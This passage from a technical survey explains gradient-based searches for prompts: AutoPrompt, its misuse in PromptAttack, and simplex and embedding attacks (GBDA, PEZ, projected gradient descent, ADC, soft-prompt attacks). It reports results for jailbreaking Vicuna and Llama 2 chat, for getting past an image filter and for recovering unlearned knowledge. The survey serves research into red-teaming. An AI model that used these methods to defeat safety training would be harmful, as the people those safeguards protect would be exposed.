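
At the end of each round, Shin and colleagues also evaluate the prompt on development data, which are examples held back from the search itself. They keep the prompt that scores best across all rounds and measure its accuracy on a separate test set.

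In outline:

```
trigger ← m mask tokens
best    ← trigger
repeat for N rounds:
    j  ← one position in the trigger
    A  ← a batch of training examples
    B  ← another batch of training examples
    g  ← average gradient of log p(correct label) at position j, on A
    C  ← the k tokens w with the largest e_w · g
    w* ← the token in C that makes the correct labels in B most probable
    trigger[j] ← w*
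    if trigger does better than best on development data:
        best ← trigger
return best
```

For prompts that retrieve facts, Shin and colleagues also exclude proper nouns and any token that is a correct answer in the training data. Otherwise the search could score well just by putting common answers into the prompt.

### What a round costs

Finding the k candidates takes about one forward and one backward pass, and testing them takes another k forward passes. With 100 candidates, a round needs about 101 forward passes and one backward pass, each on a batch of examples. Testing all 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary at one position would take about 300 times as many forward passes.

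Shin and colleagues give typical settings in the instructions published with their code. The sample search for film reviews runs for 180 rounds with 100 candidates each, so it tests 18,000 swaps. It averages each gradient over 30 batches of 24 reviews. The sample search for facts runs for 1,000 rounds with 10 candidates each, which makes 10,000 swaps for each of the 41 relations in the test.

To find the best settings for film reviews, the researchers tried 10 and 100 candidates, with one, three or five label tokens per class and three to six trigger tokens. The search for this one task took two days on eight Nvidia 2080Ti graphics cards.

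The search can be slower still when each test covers more data. Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert (2021), in *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, used AutoPrompt to write prompts for word pairs such as "Paris" and "France". They wanted the model's output vectors to be close together for pairs with the same relation, so their loss compared distances instead of using a label probability. They ran only 50 rounds with 50 candidates each, but computed the loss on the entire training set every time. The search took about a week on one V100, a data-centre graphics card. P-tuning, which optimises prompt vectors directly and never converts them into tokens, took three to four hours. They then trained RoBERTa further with each kind of prompt. The AutoPrompt version solved more analogy questions than the P-tuning version on all the test sets, though a version with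 a handwritten prompt beat both.

### Which position to change, and when to refuse a swap

Shin and colleagues write their formula for "the jth trigger token" but do not specify how to choose j. They keep the best of the k candidates but don't mention comparing it with the token already in place. In other versions of the search, Wallace and colleagues go through the positions from left to right, while Ushio and colleagues pick a position at random and ignore any candidate that doesn't improve the current loss.

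The second choice matters because each round changes only one token, and some tokens help only in combination. Suppose the current prompt has a loss of 2.0. Changing the first token alone raises it to 2.3, changing the second alone raises it to 2.2, and changing both lowers it to 1.0. A search that rejects any swap that raises the loss can't reach 1.0 by this route. One that always accepts its best candidate could get there through 2.2, but it could also move away from a good prompt and then have to rely on the development data to recover the best prompt it had tried. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their greedy search is sometimes brittle.

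### Reversing the sign

Nothing in the search requires the target to be the correct answer. Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PromptAttack*, kept AutoPrompt's template, its mask tokens at the start and its method of choosing label tokens, but searched for prompts that make the model wrong. Their candidate set contains the tokens that the gradient expects to lower the probability of the correct label most:

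V_cand = top-k_{w ∈ V} [−e_w · ∇ log p(y | prompt)]

Shi and colleagues also changed the exact tests. AutoPrompt compares candidates by the probability of the correct label, whereas they compare candidates by accuracy on the training data and keep the prompt with the lowest accuracy. This is closer to what an attacker wants, because lowering the correct label's probability doesn't always change the prediction. If the probabilities of the two classes in the earlier example fell from 0.30 and 0.09 to 0.02 and 0.01, the model would still predict the correct label.

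They tried two ways of filling the five trigger positions. One picks a random position in each round and tests all 100 candidates there. The other is a left-to-right beam search. They found that the random version sometimes left mask tokens in the prompt. This happens because ten rounds of random picks have a 48% chance of missing at least one of the five positions.

The table gives the model's accuracy with AutoPrompt's helpful prompt and with each kind of malicious one. The first three rows are for short film reviews from SST-2, the dataset used for AutoPrompt, and the others are for IMDB film reviews and Amazon video game reviews.

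| Model and reviews | AutoPrompt | Attack, random positions | Attack, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 82.3% | 44.6% | 49.1% |
| RoBERTa-base, SST-2 | 85.4% | 46.9% | 44.0% |
| RoBERTa-large, SST-2 | 89.8% | 42.4% | 33.0% |
| RoBERTa-large, IMDB | 84.5% | 43.2% | 49.7% |
| RoBERTa-large, Amazon | 87.2% | 42.0% | 46.9% |

The drops in accuracy are large, but the test reviews were split evenly between positive and negative, so guessing would score 50%. Most of the malicious prompts scored only slightly below that. They stopped the model from classifying reviews but did not reliably make it choose the wrong label. Only the 33.0% result is far below chance. Shi and colleagues compared their prompts with AutoPrompt's but not with random tokens, so it's unclear how much of the drop any meaningless prompt would have caused. In the random version, they also picked the final prompt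 by its accuracy on the test set, so the reported figures are probably lower than they would be on new reviews.

The prompt that produced the 33.0% result looked the least like ordinary text, with a perplexity of 1,506 (a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model). Shi and colleagues tried to make the attack less conspicuous by using GPT-2 to write a continuation of each candidate token. Perplexity fell to 77, but the model's accuracy rose to 49.1%, again about the level of guessing. With only 100 training examples per class, the two original versions of the attack still reduced accuracy to between 40% and 49%, compared with 66% to 80% for AutoPrompt's prompts.

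This attacker has to control the template, which the developer normally writes, and needs the target model's gradients. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) considers an attacker with less access, who searches for triggers on a public pretrained model and then tries a few of them on classifiers other people have built from it. Five-token triggers succeeded 49.9% of the time on average across six prompt-based classifiers, significantly more often than random triggers. The attack was less effective against classifiers with handwritten templates than against those whose templates added no wording, and training the classifiers on more data also weakened it.

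## What AutoPrompt's prompts showed about models

Developers pretrain a model such as BERT on unlabelled text, then usually fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of one task. If the fine-tuned model classifies film reviews well, it is hard to tell whether it learned to do so during pretraining or fine-tuning. Shin and colleagues built AutoPrompt to find out. It searches for a prompt without changing the model's weights, so they reasoned that any ability a prompt brought out came from pretraining.

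A failed prompt proves much less than a successful one, because another prompt might have worked. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) had already argued that the score with any one prompt is only a lower bound on what a model knows. On this view, a better prompt gives a tighter bound.

### Film reviews and sentence pairs

For the film reviews in SST-2, Shin and colleagues compared AutoPrompt with a prompt they had written by hand before running the search. The handwritten prompt added "this movie was ___." to each review and used "fantastic" and "terrible" as label tokens. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the model's internal vectors as input.

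| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 63.2% | 85.2% |
| AutoPrompt | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Linear probe | 83.4% | 88.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 93.5% | 96.7% |

Both models can evidently tell good reviews from bad ones without fine-tuning. The comparison with the handwritten prompt is less clear, because that prompt had only one label token per class. RoBERTa gained about 10 points from extra label tokens, which is more than AutoPrompt's 6.2-point lead, so some of that lead may come from the label tokens instead of the trigger.

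The second task was natural language inference on SICK-E, a dataset of about 10,000 sentence pairs. Because 56.7% of the pairs are neutral, Shin and colleagues also made two balanced versions, one with all three classes and one with only entailment and contradiction.

| Method | Standard | Balanced, three classes | Balanced, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing one class | 56.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
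| AutoPrompt, BERT | 62.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| AutoPrompt, RoBERTa | 65.0% | 69.3% | 87.3% |
| Linear probe, BERT | 68.0% | 49.5% | 91.9% |
| Linear probe, RoBERTa | 72.6% | 49.4% | 91.1% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 86.7% | 84.0% | 95.6% |

On the balanced three-class data, RoBERTa got twice as many pairs right as guessing would, which is the best evidence that the models had learned something about inference. On the standard dataset, AutoPrompt beat guessing by only 6 to 8 percentage points and did worse than the probes.

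RoBERTa's "contradiction" predictions were right 84.9% of the time, compared with 65.1% for entailment and 57.3% for neutral. Contradiction also had the most intelligible label tokens, and Shin and colleagues suggest that AutoPrompt works better for ideas that a natural word can express. If so, AutoPrompt's accuracy depends on the vocabulary as well as on what the model has learned.

The AutoPrompt paper also compares AutoPrompt with fine-tuning on random samples of 10, 100 and 1,000 training examples. The conference version of these results had a bug. In the corrected results, fine-tuning does better on film reviews. On sentence pairs, AutoPrompt does about as well as fine-tuned BERT and clearly better than fine-tuned RoBERTa, whose training sometimes failed. The paper's introduction still claims more broadly that AutoPrompt beats fine-tuning when data is scarce.

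### Facts

LAMA tests factual recall across 41 relations, such as place of birth, with up to 1,000 facts for each. The model receives a subject and a prompt, and it scores a point if its most probable token is the right answer. For the search, Shin and colleagues collected up to 1,000 other facts per relation, none of which were in the test. They also ran a second test on facts from the same source as these training facts.

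| Prompts for BERT | LAMA | Same source as training facts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1% | 26.4% |
| Best single prompt from Jiang and colleagues | 34.1% | 31.2% |
| AutoPrompt, five tokens | 42.9% | 45.4% |
| AutoPrompt, seven tokens | 43.3% | 45.6% |

With a single prompt per relation, AutoPrompt also beat the 39.6% that Jiang and colleagues had reached by combining up to 30 prompts. Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier work had estimated.

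The gains varied widely between relations. For an athlete's position on a team, accuracy rose from 0.5% with the handwritten prompt to 41.7% with AutoPrompt's, and for musical genre it rose from 0.8% to 55.4%. For place of birth, where "was born in" is an obvious wording, accuracy fell from 21.1% to 19.9%.

BERT scored 45.2% and RoBERTa 40.0% on facts whose answers are single tokens for both models. Because each score is only a lower bound on what the model knows, Shin and colleagues do not conclude that RoBERTa knows less.

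The AutoPrompt paper's last experiment put a sentence stating the fact before the prompt, so the model could take the answer from the text instead of recalling it. BERT got 90.7% right, compared with 58.0% for a 2017 neural network built for this task. The researchers then replaced the answer in each sentence with a random one, changing an actor's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire, for example, and searched for new prompts. BERT's accuracy fell to 56.4%, while the specialised network's stayed at 58.8%. Much of BERT's original score had come from what it already associated with the subject, and without that it did no better than the older network. AutoPrompt's prompts were still about twice as accurate on the altered sentences as handwritten ones, which scored 28.0%.

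Shin and colleagues list several limits besides the brittle greedy search. AutoPrompt needs labelled examples, and its prompts are hard to interpret. In early tests on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and RTE, another entailment dataset, neither AutoPrompt nor handwritten prompts did much better than chance. Shin and colleagues don't take this as proof that BERT lacks the relevant knowledge. They also found that when one answer dominates the training data, the search often just makes that answer more likely. This turned out to be a serious problem for the LAMA results.

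### Recalling facts or learning from the training data

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, asked whether an optimised prompt draws facts out of the model or picks up patterns from the facts used in the search. A search whose training data excludes the test facts can't learn those particular answers, but it can still learn which answers are common.

They first showed that AutoPrompt's training data contains patterns that help predict LAMA's answers. A program that always gave the most common answer in that data scored 17.3% on LAMA without using a language model. A Naive Bayes classifier, which also considers how often each word in the subject's name appears with each answer, scored 24.6%. It learned, for example, that organisations with "football" in their names tend to be members of FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

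"Factual Probing Is [MASK]" then ran the prompt searches on a copy of BERT with random weights. This network had not been trained on any text, so any correct answers had to come from the facts used to train the prompts. AutoPrompt scored 0%, while OptiPrompt, the paper's own method, scored about 20%. Like P-tuning, OptiPrompt optimises vectors instead of tokens, which gives it more freedom than AutoPrompt.

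AutoPrompt's score of zero on a random network may only mean that such a network is too hard to control with real tokens. When Zhong and colleagues reset BERT's embeddings but kept the rest of the model, AutoPrompt averaged about 4% across the relations, almost all of it from giving the most common answer. When asked which continent a place is in, it scored 57.5% by answering "Antarctica".

For six relations, AutoPrompt found prompts that made the ordinary pretrained BERT produce the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. The ban on proper nouns and correct answers kept "IBM" out of the prompt for employers, but the search found "1987adeNBC computing succeeded" instead, and BERT almost always completed it with "IBM". Such a prompt forces the same output for nearly any subject, which would be useful to an attacker but makes the prompt nearly worthless as a test of knowledge.

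The large gain on team positions has the same explanation. "Midfielder" is the answer to 41.7% of those test questions, and AutoPrompt's prompt scored 41.7% by making BERT predict "midfielder" almost every time.

Zhong and colleagues split LAMA into easy and hard facts to see how much of the overall gain might be of this kind. A fact is easy if Naive Bayes can predict it, or if BERT can after its weights or embeddings are randomized and it is fine-tuned on the training facts. About 31% of the facts are easy.

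| Prompts | All facts | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 34.1% | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt, five tokens | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beats the handwritten prompts by 26.7 points on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones. BERT may know many of the easy facts already, so this doesn't prove that the search supplied all the extra correct answers. Zhong and colleagues stress that a single correct answer doesn't show whether the model recalled it or the prompt steered the model to it.

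On some relations, AutoPrompt uncovered knowledge that a bad prompt had hidden. In the handwritten prompt for citizenship, "X is Y citizen", an adjective such as "Danish" fits the blank, but the test's answers are country names, so the prompt scored 0%. AutoPrompt got 43.1% of the hard citizenship facts right.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a fairer test called WIKI-UNI. It has the same 41 relations as LAMA but uses every answer to a relation equally often, so a model can't score well by favoring common answers. They found that a larger version of BERT gave much the same spread of answers on both datasets, although the correct answers were distributed very differently. Its answers also resembled those it gave when they hid the subject and left only the prompt, with a correlation above 0.6 in most relations. They call this guided guessing, in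 which the prompt largely determines the answers and the subject has a moderate influence.

Cao and colleagues conclude that "better" prompts are simply those whose built-in biases more closely match the test's answers. Across handwritten, mined and AutoPrompt prompts, a closer match went with a higher average score on LAMA. But three averages are weak evidence for such a general claim, and the citizenship result is hard to reconcile with it.

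Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, measured the effect on BERT more directly. They restricted BERT to answers of the right type, such as cities for a place of birth, which removes most of the penalty for badly worded prompts. AutoPrompt's prompts then scored 43.9% on LAMA, compared with 37.1% for handwritten prompts, but only 20.6% on WIKI-UNI, compared with 20.0%. Always giving BERT's top answer to AutoPrompt's prompt without a subject scored 13.5% on LAMA and 1.7% on WIKI-UNI.

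Together, these tests undermine the reading of 43.3% as a lower bound on what BERT knows. AutoPrompt's precautions stopped it from copying answers but not from learning which answers were likely, and most of its advantage disappears when that information doesn't help. The claim that BERT knows more than handwritten prompts reveal still holds for some relations, but the difference is smaller than the LAMA scores suggest.

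Later work no longer relies on finding the best prompt. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tests each fact with many differently worded prompts and finds that models hold more facts than even the best single template reveals. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) says a model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context, but knows it only if it answers correctly however the question is phrased, including in reverse. A correct answer to one optimised prompt could at most be evidence that the model encodes the fact.

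### What the odd-looking tokens do

Some of AutoPrompt's tokens are obviously related to the task. The trigger for team positions quoted in the paper's main text, "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", is ungrammatical, but most of its words relate to sport. It's less obvious what "ediatric" contributes, if anything.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied this in small left-to-right models. They took passages from Wikipedia, let the model Pythia-1.4B continue them, and searched for ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations. They used a variant of greedy coordinate gradient, a method closely related to AutoPrompt's, and analysed the 2,473 prompts that worked.

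They first removed tokens one at a time as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 60% of the prompts, by an average of 1.9 tokens. The search has to fill a fixed number of positions, so some tokens are probably there only to fill them. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and other non-linguistic tokens made up 32.9% of the removed tokens and 24.5% of those that remained.

The last token could almost never be removed, and replacing it nearly always ruined the continuation. It was also the most natural part of the prompt. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occur in Pythia's training data, but the last token and the first token of the continuation form a pair about as common as those in ordinary text. In one example, the prompt ends in "aircraft regain" and the model continues with "power and the plane crashed into the sea."

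The tokens in between act partly like keywords. Replacing "Dad" with "meal" in one prompt changed the continuation from protecting "his family" to protecting "his food". The order of the tokens also matters. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled all the tokens except the last, the average overlap with the original continuation dropped to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest that some neighbouring tokens, such as the pieces of a single word, have to stay together.

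Ordinary text behaved similarly. More than 99% of the original Wikipedia passages could be shortened without changing the continuation, with 57% of the tokens removed on average, and the last token was again by far the most important. The strange prompts therefore seem to rely on how these models process any text.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found a similar pattern in 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They removed each token in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. One token usually mattered far more than the rest, and in many prompts it was a punctuation mark, typically at the end. In the two models whose training data they could check, the optimised prompts also used rarer tokens than ordinary prompts did. They suspect the model learned less about rare tokens during training, which may give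 those tokens a stronger signal in the search.

A simple classifier can easily tell the activity that optimised prompts produce inside a model from the activity that ordinary text produces, even when the outputs are similar. In most layers, switching off the features that distinguish the two did about as much damage to ordinary prompts as to optimised ones, although Melamed and colleagues had expected the optimised prompts to depend on those features more.

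Both studies used left-to-right models and prompts tailored to a single text. AutoPrompt's triggers have to work for many inputs, and a masked model can also read tokens after the blank, so the last token may matter less in its prompts and the other tokens may matter more. Ishibashi and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Melamed and colleagues, tested AutoPrompt's prompts for natural language inference and found them highly sensitive to both reordering and removal of tokens.

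## Searching over weighted mixtures of tokens

AutoPrompt runs the model only on real tokens and uses the gradient to choose the next swap. Another family of methods lets each position hold a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary during the search. The weights are real numbers, so an attacker can lower the loss by ordinary gradient descent, as in attacks on images, and adjust every position at once. The hard part is converting each mixture back into a single token afterwards.

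### The simplex and the rounding error

A mixture generalises the one-hot vector. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the weights at one position form a vector w of V numbers, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The set of all such vectors is the probability simplex:

Δ = {w : wᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1}

The simplex is a line segment for two tokens and a triangle for three, and its corners are the one-hot vectors. The model receives the weighted sum of the embeddings, Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ, as in the one-hot lookup.

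Take the tokens "sun" and "the", and let w be the weight on "the", so that "sun" has weight 1 − w. Suppose the loss along the segment between them is

L(w) = 0.1 + 10(w − 0.4)²

Gradient descent settles at w = 0.4, a blend of 60% "sun" and 40% "the" that no text can produce. The loss there is 0.1, which means the target output has a probability of 90%. At the nearest corner, "sun", the loss is 1.7 and the probability is 18%. At the other corner, "the", the loss is 3.7.

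The corners of the simplex are single tokens, so the best mixture is always at least as good as the best text, and can be far better. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, report that optimised mixtures usually spread their weight over many tokens, and that the loss rises sharply when each position is rounded to the token with the most weight. With 20 positions, the attacker rounds all 20 at once.

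### GBDA: drawing texts at random

In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) search for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text. Their gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA) uses a table of scores, Θ, with a row for each position and a column for each token. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities by exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Drawing one token from each row produces a text, and the attack optimizes the table so that these texts have a low average loss.

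A random draw has no useful gradient, since a slight change in the scores either leaves the drawn token as it was or replaces it with another. GBDA therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax, which produces a mixture close to one-hot. It adds random noise gⱼ to each score in a row, divides by a temperature T, and applies the softmax:

wⱼ = exp((Θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵥ + gᵥ)/T)

Suppose two tokens have scores of 1 and 0, and the noise raises them to 1.2 and 1.5. At T = 1 the weights are 0.43 and 0.57. At T = 0.1 they are 0.05 and 0.95, so the mixture is almost a real token. At each step, GBDA draws ten such mixtures and moves the scores against the average gradient. After 100 steps, it draws up to 100 real texts from the final probabilities and stops at the first one that fools the model.

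Guo and colleagues designed the attack to edit existing texts, so the original tokens start with high scores and the loss penalizes clumsy wording and changes of meaning. On news articles, it cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 95.1% to 2.5%, at about 20 seconds per article. Any search over tokens can be affected when the chosen tokens are submitted as text, because the model's software may split that text differently. For example, the fragments "jui" and "cy" join to form "juicy", which is then split into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this changed about 2% of tokens and rarely made the attack fail, and their reported figures account for it.

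The Gumbel-softmax keeps each sample close to one-hot, but it doesn't make the underlying probabilities concentrate on one token, as Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*. If the best token at each of 20 positions has a probability of 0.9, a draw contains all 20 of them only 12% of the time. This does little harm when many different texts would fool a classifier, but it matters more when only a few combinations work.

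### PEZ: gradients from real tokens

PEZ, which Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoids running the model on blends at all. It stores a free vector for each position, as long as an embedding, so strictly speaking it has no mixture weights. Each step finds the real token nearest to each vector, runs the model on those tokens, and computes the gradient there. It then applies that gradient to the unrounded vectors:

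P′ = nearest real embeddings to P

P ← P − γ∇L(P′)

Here P holds the vectors and γ is the step size. At the end, PEZ rounds P one last time.

In the earlier toy example with tokens A to D, a search that rounded after every small step never left A. PEZ also computes the gradient at A each time, but the steps add up in its continuous copy. After six steps the copy is at (0.6, 0.12), where the nearest token is B, the best in the vocabulary.

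The gradient at B still has a small component that pushes the copy slowly upwards until, 25 steps later, the nearest token is C. The true loss then jumps from 1.5 to 2.3, and the next step leads back to B. PEZ has no exact test that could reject C, so a search that ended there would return it. The version in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) avoids this problem by keeping the best prompt found over its 3,000 steps.

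Wen and colleagues took the idea of keeping a continuous copy, which lets many small gradients add up, from the training of neural networks whose weights can have only a few values. In their tests, the copy helped only a little. On film reviews with GPT-2 Large, PEZ's prompts reached 88.1% accuracy, against 87.6% for a search that rounded after every step. Prompt vectors that never had to become tokens did noticeably better, at 93.4%. On news articles, PEZ beat the other token searches by about two percentage points.

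Wen and colleagues mainly wrote prompts for classifiers and image generators. They also used PEZ to get past one image service's word filter, which is a much easier target than a chat model trained to refuse. They found a prompt that reproduced a blocked picture without using the banned word.

### Projected gradient descent on the weights

Geisler and colleagues return to mixtures, but they optimise the weights directly instead of computing them from scores. Their projected gradient descent starts from random weights and repeats four operations at each position.

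Each step first subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights. This usually takes them off the simplex, so the step then moves them to the nearest point on it by subtracting the same constant from every weight and setting any negative result to zero. If the gradient update gives (0.7, 0.5, −0.1), the constant is 0.1 and the result is (0.6, 0.4, 0). The third token drops out, whereas a softmax would have left it with a small positive weight.

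The third operation limits how evenly the remaining weight is spread. As a measure of spread, Geisler and colleagues use a form of entropy called the Gini index:

S(w) = 1 − Σᵢ wᵢ²

It is 0 for a one-hot vector and rises as the weights become more even. For (0.6, 0.4, 0) it is 0.48. If the limit is 0.32, the method makes the weights less even until they reach (0.8, 0.2, 0), which meets the limit exactly. A schedule tightens and loosens the limit during the search.

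Finally, the method takes the token with the largest weight at each position, runs the model on the resulting text, and records the loss. It saves the best text so far, so a good result isn't lost if the mixture drifts, and restarts from that text if the search stalls for too long. On one prompt for Falcon 7B, a chat model with a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, these steps reduced the choice at each position to about ten tokens.

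Geisler and colleagues gave each attack 60 seconds per prompt on the chat model Vicuna. Projected gradient descent succeeded on 87% of prompts and greedy coordinate gradient, the token-swapping search of Zou and colleagues, on 83%. GBDA succeeded on 40%, although Geisler and colleagues call it "virtually unable to fool aligned LLMs". An attack counted as successful if the answer lacked certain stock refusal phrases, which is a lenient test. The times for projected gradient descent are averages over 25 prompts attacked in parallel.

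The entropy limit had less effect than its place in the method suggests. Removing it raised the average loss from 0.078 to 0.085, a difference no larger than the standard errors of about 0.01. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over GBDA to optimising the weights on the simplex. They add that the search sometimes takes many steps to find a better real text, so the method reduces the rounding error without eliminating it.

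A later version in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) caps the size of the gradient at each position, because an occasional huge gradient would distort the optimiser's running averages. It also converts the rounded tokens to text and back, so that the search uses the tokens the model would actually receive.

### ADC: fewer tokens as the loss falls

Hu and colleagues' adaptive dense-to-sparse optimisation, or ADC, also keeps weights on the simplex. It differs in how it decides when to make them sparse. After each gradient step, it keeps the S largest weights at every position, sets the others to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The number S depends on how well the attack is going:

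S = exp(number of target tokens that the model predicts wrongly)

With 11 wrong predictions, S is about 60,000, which is larger than the vocabulary of many models, so S imposes no restriction. With five it is 148, with two it is 7, and with none it is 1, which leaves a single real token at each position. The paper also gives a version of the rule that uses the loss instead of the count, which lets S fall smoothly.

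When S is not a whole number, ADC gives some positions one more token than others. In Hu and colleagues' example, S is 1.2 and there are 20 positions, so ADC picks four at random to hold two tokens each, and the other 16 hold one.

Another toy example shows why this helps. Three positions can each hold "sun" or "the", with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ on "the", and the loss is lowest when these weights add up to 1:

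L = 0.1 + 2(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ − 1)²

Suppose gradient descent reaches weights of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) on "the", where the loss is 0.1. Rounding all three positions at once gives "sun sun sun", with a loss of 2.1. Rounding only the first position to "sun" raises the loss to 0.28, and gradient descent brings it back to 0.1 by raising the other two weights to 0.45 and 0.55. Rounding the second position to "sun" then raises the loss to about 0.5. Gradient descent responds by raising the third weight to 1, which gives "sun sun the", real text with a loss of 0.1.

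Rounding a little at a time creates smaller errors than rounding everything at the end, and the positions that are still free can compensate for them. ADC is more flexible than the toy search because it chooses the positions again at each step, and a token with zero weight can come back. Because S depends on the target predictions, the restriction becomes tight only once the mixture is close to producing the target, and S rises again if the restriction makes the predictions worse.

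Hu and colleagues tested the idea by fixing S instead of adapting it. They used AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, and judged the answers with a separate classifier.

| Tokens allowed per position | Success on Vicuna | Success on Llama 2 chat |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

The adaptive rule makes a large difference on Llama 2 chat, which is harder to attack than Vicuna. Using three tokens probably fails because of the rounding error again, since those mixtures never have to come close to real text. With one token, the search has too little freedom. On Vicuna, two tokens work almost as well as the adaptive rule.

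Momentum matters as well as sparsity. ADC's optimiser uses very high momentum, so each step mostly continues in the direction of earlier ones. Without momentum, the success rate fell to 11.9% on Vicuna and 4.0% on Llama 2 chat, even with the adaptive rule. Hu and colleagues explain that a single gradient taken at a sparse point may not be very helpful.

They also argue against GBDA's use of a softmax to compute the weights. With a softmax, the gradient for a token's score is proportional to the token's current weight. A weight of 0.001 therefore scales the gradient by 0.001, and a token whose weight has fallen that low can hardly regain it.

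On Llama 2 chat, greedy coordinate gradient succeeded on 53.8% of the same requests and ADC on 96.2%. On Vicuna, both succeeded on more than 99%. But when the task was to make Llama 2 chat reproduce an exact string, ADC succeeded 32.6% of the time and greedy coordinate gradient 41.3%. ADC's large, fixed step size makes it slow to finish once the loss is low. Hu and colleagues therefore combined the two methods, running ADC first and, if it failed, passing its best tokens to greedy coordinate gradient for 100 rounds. This raised exact matches to 75.4%. Gradient descent on mixtures evidently gets close to a solution quickly, while testing single swaps exactly works better for the last few corrections. ADC later became the basis for one of the strongest searches in *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents designed attack algorithms.

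### Memory and model runs

The table compares the methods for 20 positions, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and embeddings of length 4,096. The last column counts runs for one input and one starting point.

| Method | Numbers stored | Where it computes the gradient | How it gets real tokens | Model runs per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 640,000 | Random mixtures, nearly one-hot | Draws up to 100 texts at the end | 10 forward, 10 backward |
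| PEZ | 81,920 | Nearest real tokens | Rounds to the nearest embedding | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Projected gradient descent | 640,000 | Mixtures with limited entropy | Takes the heaviest tokens at every step | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| ADC | 640,000 | Mixtures with a limited number of tokens | Takes the heaviest tokens at every step | 2 forward, 1 backward |

The weights need little memory for a short suffix. At four bytes each, 640,000 weights take up 2.6 megabytes, and the optimiser's running averages add a few more megabytes. By comparison, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes at half precision. But the table of weights grows with the length of the text, and Guo and colleagues call it excessive for long inputs in which only a few tokens need to change.

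Most of the compute goes to running the model. Greedy coordinate gradient, in the configuration that Hu and colleagues used, tests 512 swaps per round for up to 500 rounds. If a backward pass takes as much compute as a forward pass, as they assume, the total is about 257,000 runs. ADC needs three runs per step and takes up to 5,000 steps from each of 16 starting points, in case some work poorly, for a maximum of 240,000 runs. ADC often succeeded early, and its attacks on Llama 2 chat took 11.1 minutes on average, compared with 20.6 for greedy coordinate gradient.

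### Feeding vectors to the model directly

An attacker who controls the model's internals can skip the conversion to tokens. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, append free vectors to the embeddings of a request and optimise them until the model begins to comply. Each step moves every coordinate by the same small amount, in whichever direction lowers the loss. The vectors don't have to be close to any token or mixture of tokens.

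Such an attack produces vectors that can't be typed as text, which is what hosted services accept. It therefore works only for someone who runs the model on their own hardware, and its success rates aren't comparable with those of the methods above. Anyone with that access could also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Schwinn and colleagues compared the two approaches on Llama 2. After 90 steps of optimisation on 130 requests, a single set of vectors got past refusals on 93.6% of other requests, compared with 88.8% after 50 steps of fine-tuning. The vectors also needed only a quarter as much memory as fine-tuning. When they optimised new vectors for each request, the target answer appeared after nine steps on average, which they report is four orders of magnitude faster than comparable token searches.

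The method is useful as a stress test because the model converts every text into a sequence of vectors. If no vector sequence of a given length could produce an output, no text of that length could either. The reverse doesn't hold, so a successful embedding attack shows that the model can still produce the output, but not that some text prompt would elicit it.

Schwinn and colleagues applied this test to a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. It answered 3.6% of 55 questions correctly, compared with 34.5% for the original model. The best embedding attack raised the 3.6% to 30.9%, but that figure counts a question as answered if any of many attempts was right, whereas the other two allow one attempt each. Drawing 100 random answers to each question from the model, without an attack, reached 27.8%, so an ordinary user could recover most of the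 supposedly deleted knowledge by asking repeatedly.

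## Coordinate ascent and the first tests on aligned chat models

In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) returned to swapping real tokens one position at a time, as AutoPrompt does. Their method is ARCA (autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent). Coordinate ascent raises a score by changing one variable while holding the others fixed. Here each variable is the token at one position.

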